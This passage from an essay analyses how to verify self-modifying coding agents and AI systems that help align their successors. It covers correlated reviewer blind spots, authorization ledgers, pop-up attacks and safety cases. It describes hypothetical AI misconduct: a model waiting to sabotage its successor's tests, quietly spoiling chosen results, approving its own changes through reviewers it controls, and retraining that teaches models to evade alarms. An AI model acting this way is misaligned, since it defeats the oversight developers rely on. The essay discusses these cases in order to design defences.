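Hatta considers exact repetition an engineering problem rather than an impossibility. He cites researchers who exactly reproduced the training of seven deep-learning models. He also cites Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a trained 8-billion-parameter model 1,000 times and got identical outputs. This reduced the system's throughput by about 61.5 percent, and another team later cut the loss to about 34 percent.

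These results are encouraging, but repeating the training with the same tools corresponds only to step 1 of Wheeler's test. A corrupted training library would produce the same corrupted weights again. With compilers, step 3 removes the differences that T introduced. Training has no equivalent step, so any rounding differences from a second library remain in the weights. Hatta's stated tolerance would allow for them, but then someone has to show that no harmful change could fit within it.

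Even an exact match would show only where the weights came from. Wheeler's test is useful because people can read the compiler's source, but nobody can read billions of documents and predict how a model trained on them will review code. If the model learns from those documents that skipping certificate checks is normal, a perfect rebuild will have the same habit. A rebuild can still show that nobody tampered with the weights after training.

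Under requirement 6, if a system rewrites its own training code, the new code must also give reproducible results. Hatta leaves this as a research target. He knows of no design that demonstrably achieves it, and he connects the difficulty to the unsolved questions about tiling agents. Even a solution would not guarantee soundness, since the reviewer that skips its own folder does so reproducibly. Requirement 5 is much more practical for the owner, who can get most of it by keeping the agent's version history on a server that the agent can't change.

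### Two checks with the same blind spot

If the owner can't run an exact comparison, she can combine several imperfect checks. This helps less if the checks miss the same flaws.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of flaws. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Now suppose that both run on similar models with the same misconception about security, and that this blind spot covers 5 percent of all flaws. Both always miss those. To reach 10 percent overall, each must also miss 5 of the remaining 95 percent, which is about 5.3 percent of them. If those other misses are independent, the share of flaws that both reviewers miss is

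0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

Each reviewer is as good as before, but the pair now misses more than five times as many flaws. The table shows how likely change 1 is to be flawed after every reviewer passes it, if it started with a 10 percent chance of a flaw.

| Reviewers | Flaws all miss, if independent | Flaws all miss, with shared blind spot | Chance change 1 is flawed, if independent | Chance change 1 is flawed, with shared blind spot |
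| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 0.11% | 0.58% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.01% | 0.55% |

If the reviewers share a blind spot, adding more of them can never get the owner to the 0.04 percent calculated earlier. Adding a different kind of check helps far more. A crude script that misses half of all flaws, but fails independently of the two reviewers, would lower the share of flaws that gets past every check from 5.3 to 2.6 percent. A third similar reviewer would lower it only to 5.0 percent.

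### Measuring whether reviewers fail together

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem argues that reviewers from different teams or companies aren't necessarily independent if the teams use related models. He proposes measuring independence directly.

Let b be the chance that the builder makes a mistake on a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Both vary from task to task. The average chance that a mistake is made and missed is

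average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the checker tends to miss mistakes on the same tasks where the builder tends to make them. Suppose half the tasks are hard, and b and t are both 2 percent on easy tasks and 18 percent on hard ones. Each averages 10 percent, so if they were independent, 1 percent of tasks would end in a missed mistake. The actual figure is 1.64 percent.

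Ghanem's measure, ρ, divides the actual figure by the predicted one, which gives 1.64 here. To measure it, the owner could compare how often the reviewer misses the agent's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from other sources. If it misses 30 of 100 mistakes by the agent but only 10 of 100 from other sources, ρ is 3. She should measure ρ separately for different kinds of flaw, and again whenever she changes a model.

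Ghanem reports no new experiment, and he labels the idea that AI builders, defenders and testers all fail together as a hypothesis. But he cites several related results:

- In a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, at least 62 percent of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors.
- Five coding agents, running 23 different models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.
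- In another experiment, voting among five programs from different models brought less than half of the improvement that independence would have predicted.

Different models therefore help, but much less than simple multiplication suggests. Ghanem also cites evidence that language models favour their own output more strongly the better they recognise it, and that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. So a stronger reviewer model may be more accurate on average but less independent of the agent.

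People make correlated mistakes too. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, people separately wrote 27 programs, which failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A human auditor's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's than another model's would, but she can lose this advantage by reading the model's verdict first. So the owner should write down what she thinks of change 1 before she looks at any automated review.

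### Evidence that can't approve itself

Evidence rules are of little use if the agent can approve its own changes. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a system that prevents this by keeping permissions outside the agent. Each new version of an agent starts in quarantine. It may submit a report on itself as evidence, but activation also requires evidence from independent sources. A separate ledger records which version is active and what it may do.

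The system classifies a source as independent based on who controls it, regardless of its name. Suppose an agent starts three reviewers called Security, Quality and Compliance, and all three approve its new version. The agent controls them, so their approval doesn't count as independent evidence.

Zhu and Wang prove that a version can't certify itself under this design, provided the ledger is sound, the records are authentic and every protected action passes through the system. They also ran 32 prepared decisions through two implementations and got the expected answer in all 64 runs, which shows that the software follows its rules in the cases they chose. The prototype relies on a fixed list of who controls which source and doesn't verify who is sending a message, so a real deployment would have to add that check.

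The design doesn't ensure that the evidence is good. Two companies could run separate reviewers on the same model, and the system could count the reviewers as independent because neither company controls the other. The reviewers could still share the blind spot in the table above. The owner needs separate control so that the agent can't dictate the verdict, and a low ρ so that the reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

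The ledger and the list of controllers are also part of the seed. Someone has to check them from outside before the system can enforce anything.

### Testing the seed later

An owner who switched the reviewer on without enough evidence can still get that evidence later from an outside check. She has to test the original change 1, because a copy from the agent could differ. Wheeler recommends protected copies of the original material, ideally several kept by different people, and more than one kind of hash to confirm that they match. If she saved nothing at the time, she may never know whether she is testing the right code.

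The checker also must not depend on change 1, which rules out even a separate tool if the agent wrote or configured it. Wheeler would ideally choose a compiler T that no version of the suspect compiler had ever compiled. Even a new model from another developer could have learned some of the agent's habits if its training data included code the agent published.

Wheeler has more confidence in a checker for detecting deliberate attacks if it is older than the suspect compiler, because its developers could hardly have planned for a compiler that didn't exist yet. The owner is probably more worried about honest mistakes. A newer checker may be better at finding those, because it may recognise kinds of flaw that nobody knew about when the agent wrote change 1.

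Reading change 1 and the current code is not enough. Suppose change 40 made the reviewer skip a folder, changes 41 to 60 put bad code there, and change 61 removed the skip. The first and latest versions of the reviewer would both look fine. Wheeler calls the equivalent trick with compilers a "pop-up" attack. He recommends testing every release before using it to build the next one, or at least testing at unpredictable times.

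If the review finds a serious flaw in change 1, the later approvals are in doubt too. Under Zhu and Wang's rule for a similar case, revoking an early version's authority also revokes the authority of every later version that depends on it, including copies that were offline at the time. A later version can continue only if an authority outside that line of descent gives it new permission. The owner could likewise treat changes 2 to 300 as unapproved until a sound reviewer has passed them.

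## AI that helps to align its successors

AI developers want AI systems to do much of the research that makes later systems safe. The first system they trust with this work would be a first change. It might design the training methods and tests for its successor, which might do the same for the next system. A flaw in the first system could therefore affect every later check. People may also find it harder to step in than the owner of a coding agent would, because the later systems could be too capable for anyone to check unaided.

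Developers hand over safety research when they rely on a system's results without being able to check them well. A researcher who has a model write the code for an experiment hasn't handed anything over if they read the code and understand the result. But the handover can be gradual. If models produce ten times as much research next year and people read the same amount, people will have handed over most of it without deciding to.

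### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. The 26 percent figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends partly on the judgment of the systems being measured.

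OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still choose what to study. It hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI wants that system to make progress on alignment as well as deep learning.

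All of these figures come from the companies. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined benchmark index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from Anthropic adding training compute faster. Its best guess is that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*.

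In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is consistent with overall progress only doubling. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. The polls are weak evidence, though, because they were informal and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help.

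Most of the speed-up comes from people using models as assistants, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have handed its research over to them yet. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment about the most important evidence.

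### A threshold that is hard to date

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated research, which is met if a model becomes able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of progress in a single year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

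On 10 November 2026, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that it based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, while the claim to investors was about where the research was heading.

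Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months before. In August, it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version of the report that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it hadn't. Anthropic has also acknowledged in a filing that it has sometimes recognised a significant acceleration only afterwards.

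The owner of a coding agent can usually look up when change 1 went in, but an AI developer may not learn which model its safety work first depended on until several later models have built on that work. The developer could make this easier to trace by recording now which model wrote or graded each test.

### The case for handing over

People who favour handing over don't think human researchers have to work out how to align systems far more capable than themselves. They think people need only build a good replacement for human researchers:

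1. People can build a system about as capable as the best human safety researchers.
2. If it is also at least as trustworthy as they are, letting it do their work adds no risk.
3. It can work faster and in many copies, so more safety research will get done before a much more capable system arrives.
4. When it comes to build its own successor, it will face the decision that people faced, and should handle it at least as well.

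Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has long argued for a version of this approach. He thinks the first system can be fairly narrow, since it only has to be good at alignment research and aligned well enough to do it honestly. People also tend to find judging research easier than producing it, so they could check the work of a system with better ideas than theirs.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, safety research will fall behind unless it uses AI too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same concern and asks whether models that already help to build their successors could help as much with aligning them. A shortage of people also makes using AI for alignment research more attractive. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues say they have far more promising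 research directions than researchers to pursue them.

Step 2 is less safe than it looks because if one copy of a model is untrustworthy, the others probably are too. Suppose each researcher has a 5 percent chance of being seriously untrustworthy, and ten of them vote on whether a new model is safe. If they are independent, the chance that most of them are untrustworthy is about 3 in a million. If the voters are instead ten copies of one model with the same 5 percent chance, the chance that most are untrustworthy is still 5 percent. Human researchers aren't fully independent, since they read the same papers and often share assumptions, but they are much more independent than copies.

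Developers could instead use a varied group of models, hoping that they would notice each other's lapses. This helps only to the extent that the models have different faults and blind spots.

Step 4 also assumes that the system stays trustworthy when the task changes. A model might do honest work on every six-month project while planning to betray its developers when they ask it to design its successor, and its good record would not reveal the plan. Defenders reply that people may be able to detect such a plan in the model's written reasoning or its internal activity, and that this is easier than directly aligning a vastly more capable system. It may be easier, but someone still has to show that the detection works, because finding no plan with an untested detector would be poor evidence that none exists.

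If the system is only slightly imperfect, supporters can appeal to the basin-of-attraction argument that a cooperative system helps people correct its remaining mistakes. That argument applies to systems already disposed to accept correction, so it doesn't help people find out whether the first system is.

### Can flawed judges train a better judge?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the work on tiling agents, doubts that people can get the trustworthy system in the first place. Developers train a model by rewarding work that its judges approve of. If the judges can't tell good safety research from research that only seems good, they will reward both, and the model will learn to be convincing. Training an AI judge on their verdicts doesn't help, because it will learn their mistakes too.

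Human judges' mistakes do more harm to a model trained on their verdicts when the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the judges assess 1,000 research proposals and get 100 wrong. If the mistakes are random, the model has no pattern to learn from them, and it may learn the rule behind the other 900 verdicts and become more accurate than the judges. But if the judges' 100 mistakes are all approvals of proposals that raise a benchmark score without fixing the underlying problem, the model will learn that such proposals are good, and more verdicts from the same judges will reinforce this error.

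So flawed judges can train a better judge, but they can't correct errors they all make for the same reason. Alignment research probably contains some errors of this kind, because the field is young and nobody has yet been able to test its assumptions on a system much more capable than people.

Wen and colleagues provide some evidence for optimism. They gave autonomous agents the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and refined their methods, and they outperformed human researchers. The problem resembles the situation Yudkowsky worries about, with the weaker model in place of the flawed judges. A strong model may already know much that its supervisor doesn't, and training then only has to bring that knowledge out.

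However, researchers can usually score this kind of experiment because they know the right answers and withhold them from the models. They can then see whether the strong model has outperformed its supervisor or copied its mistakes. When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can't check this, and a model that copied its supervisor's mistakes would seem to have learned well.

Leike's point that research is easier to judge than to produce has a similar limit. A person can rerun an experiment to check it, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself, but she can't test whether a training method will still work on a system a hundred times as capable as today's, because no such system exists. By the time one does, the developer may have used the method to build it.

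In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, Michael Dickens objects to the whole plan of having AI solve alignment. He argues that a developer with this plan is admitting that its own people don't know how to solve alignment, and therefore don't know how hard it is. They are proposing to solve it with a method nobody has ever used, when failure could kill everyone.

The best reply is that if much more capable systems are coming soon anyway, human researchers seem even less likely to align them without AI's help. That is a good argument for using AI in safety research, but only while the premise about timing holds. If developers can wait, people could use the time to study the first system before depending on it.

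Developers can wait at least a little. In late November, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January to strengthen its safety and security, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. This suggests that competition limits how long a single company will wait, so the answer to Dickens depends partly on whether several companies can agree to wait.

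### Ten failures that models learned to fix

The strongest evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from an Anthropic study published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude ten types of model failure to mitigate, all of which public benchmarks already measured. The failures included deception, flattering users instead of informing them, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

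The automated researcher proposed training methods and data, tried them out and used the results to improve its next attempt. It had to raise several safety scores at once without making the model less capable. A fix could easily do well only on the benchmark it was designed for, so the researchers also tested the methods on benchmarks they had withheld, on larger models, and with Petri. Petri is an open-source tool that simulates long conversations with someone trying to make the model misbehave.

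Anthropic reports that Claude found fixes for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks, in Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as those Claude had worked with. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's score and the target, compared with 20 percent for human researchers.

This result is impressive, and the extra tests make it much more convincing than a good score on the original benchmarks would be. They check the fixes independently, as long as Claude had no part in building them. The comparison with people is a little harder to interpret because Claude made its gains through repeated testing, and a machine that can try ideas around the clock has a large advantage when every attempt gets a score. People may do relatively better when the hard part is deciding what to measure.

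Somebody had already decided that here. The researchers chose the failures and the benchmarks, and the benchmarks then told Claude whether each attempt was an improvement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research brings aligned AI closer. They chose these failures because public benchmarks made them measurable.

### From measured work to unmeasured work

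Much of the research a developer would want to hand over has no such score. It includes deciding whether a test for deception would catch a model that knew about the test, and whether a method that works today will fail on a more capable system. A developer might hope that a model proven reliable on measured problems will be just as reliable on these.

Success on measured problems shows that the model is competent, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can be trusted on work nobody measures. A model that cared only about scores would work hard on the ten failures too, and so would one that was waiting for a chance to sabotage something important. Good results do little to rule out either.

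Developers can test a model on some kinds of work they don't normally measure. They could give the model a research question that a human team has already answered in secret, or hide a mistake in the data and see whether the model reports it. These tests are informative if the model can't tell them from real assignments. More capable models may be better at telling the difference, so developers would need to keep inventing new tests.

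Experts could also examine a random sample of the model's research in depth. If they check 59 results and find no serious errors, they can be 95 percent confident that at most 5 percent of all the results contain a serious error they would have noticed. For most purposes, that would be a good reason to trust the rest.

A random sample helps much less if the model deliberately spoils only a few results. Suppose it produces 1,000 results, and the one it spoils is the test that decides whether its successor is safe. A sample of 59 has about a 6 percent chance of including that test. People should therefore choose which results to check by how much depends on them, and check the successor's tests first, however reliable the rest of the research has been.

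### Trusting models because they are weak

A common proposal is to rely on current models for safety research because they are too weak to sabotage it unnoticed. This nearly exempts the first system from having to be shown trustworthy, since it relies on the model's limitations instead of evidence.

The limitations are some evidence of safety, and METR's agreement that risks from the July models were low supports relying on that evidence for now. But developers want a model that can find subtle faults in training and testing, and such a model can probably also introduce them. The proposal works only while models are strong enough to be useful but too weak to hide sabotage. Nobody knows how long that period will last, and the next model could end it.

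One of Anthropic's new rules deals with that step. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a new frontier model, nobody may use it for research aimed at building more capable models. The rule doesn't apply to safety research, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*, a Russian news report.

Safety research produces the tests for later models, so Anthropic's exception could let a new model start contributing to those tests on its first day, before people have had two weeks to study it. The exception is understandable, since delaying safety research would seem to defeat the purpose. But Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by letting a new model work immediately on problems with clear scores, like the ten failures, and making it wait before it designs or grades any test for its successor. Two weeks is also short. METR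 needed 11 weeks to study a different question at Anthropic and was still highly uncertain at the end.

There will likely be less and less time to verify a model before it starts helping to build its successor. As Rodriguez points out, each model that speeds up research brings the next one sooner.

### Many chances to catch a bad model

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, suggests that developers prepare for the first attempt at alignment to go wrong. He compares their safeguards to the bumpers along a bowling lane, which keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter. Developers would set up many partly independent checks for misalignment, such as examining the model's internal workings, testing it with tempting opportunities to misbehave and monitoring what it does in use. When a check finds signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and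 try again.

This approach aims to make the residual risk small without requiring proof that the first system is aligned. It uses several methods together, each too unreliable to rely on alone. The result depends on how often the methods fail together and on what people do when an alarm goes off.

Suppose one training run in five produces a misaligned model, the alarms together catch 90 percent of these, and they never go off for an aligned one. Out of 1,000 runs, 800 produce aligned models, 180 produce misaligned models that set off an alarm, and 20 produce misaligned models that set off none. If developers discard every model that sets off an alarm and train another, the model they keep has a 2.4 percent chance of being misaligned (20 out of 820).

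Discarding a frontier model is expensive, so developers might instead keep training the 180 until the alarms stop. If this fixes the misalignment in half of them and only hides it in the other half, another 90 misaligned models get through. The chance that the accepted model is misaligned is then 11 percent. The alarms haven't changed, but the developers have trained some of the models to avoid them. They should keep at least one method out of the retraining, as Chen and colleagues did with their withheld benchmarks.

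Anthropic's plans for the threshold include safeguards of this type. Zinner describes a policy of recording critical development activity and using AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. The company also plans systematic alignment assessments that combine adversarial tests with attempts to interpret the model's internals. Using AI to monitor other AI is worthwhile, but a monitor from the same line of models as the system it checks may have the same faults.

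Claude is also becoming part of the systems that people would use to detect its misbehavior. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and is replacing third-party software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Replacing that software removes a real risk of attack through outside suppliers, but it makes more of the trusted base depend on Claude. People could limit this problem by running the logging and monitoring on software that no Claude model has written or changed.

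### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which require the developer to state its claims, the evidence for them and why that evidence is good enough, so that someone else can look for gaps.

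Of these proposals, it comes closest to holding the first system to the same standard as later ones, because the developer has to make the case before anything depends on the result. For a model that will design its successor's tests, the case would have to show at least that:

- the model is good at this work, judging by tasks whose answers people know;
- it isn't doing the work badly on purpose, or people would notice if it were;
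- the tests behind both of these claims came from somewhere other than the model;
- people could trace and withdraw everything it contributed if the case turned out to be wrong.

Anthropic's study is good evidence for the first of these claims, at least on problems that can be scored. The claim about sabotage is much harder to support, and the whole case can be no stronger than its weakest claim. Even if each of the four had an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only about 81 percent.

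Another difficulty is that there is no model to test before a training run starts, so a developer has to argue from the previous model and its own plans. Anthropic also relied on expectations when it decided that it had met its threshold. If training stops at intervals, people can test the partly trained model before each new stage, and the developer can base its case more on observation and less on forecasts.

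A developer could also ask the current model to write the safety case for the next one, especially if the evidence runs to thousands of pages. The model might find mistakes that people would miss, and there is no harm in using it for that. But if it also designed the next model's training and chose the tests, its safety case would be an inherited check on its own work. Someone else would have to confirm the evidence and decide whether the argument holds.

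Amodei has proposed legislation that would give this decision to outsiders. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would run mandatory tests. Regulators could block training as well as release. His plan would also give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. They would need it because Anthropic was least willing to publish the evidence that METR found most informative.
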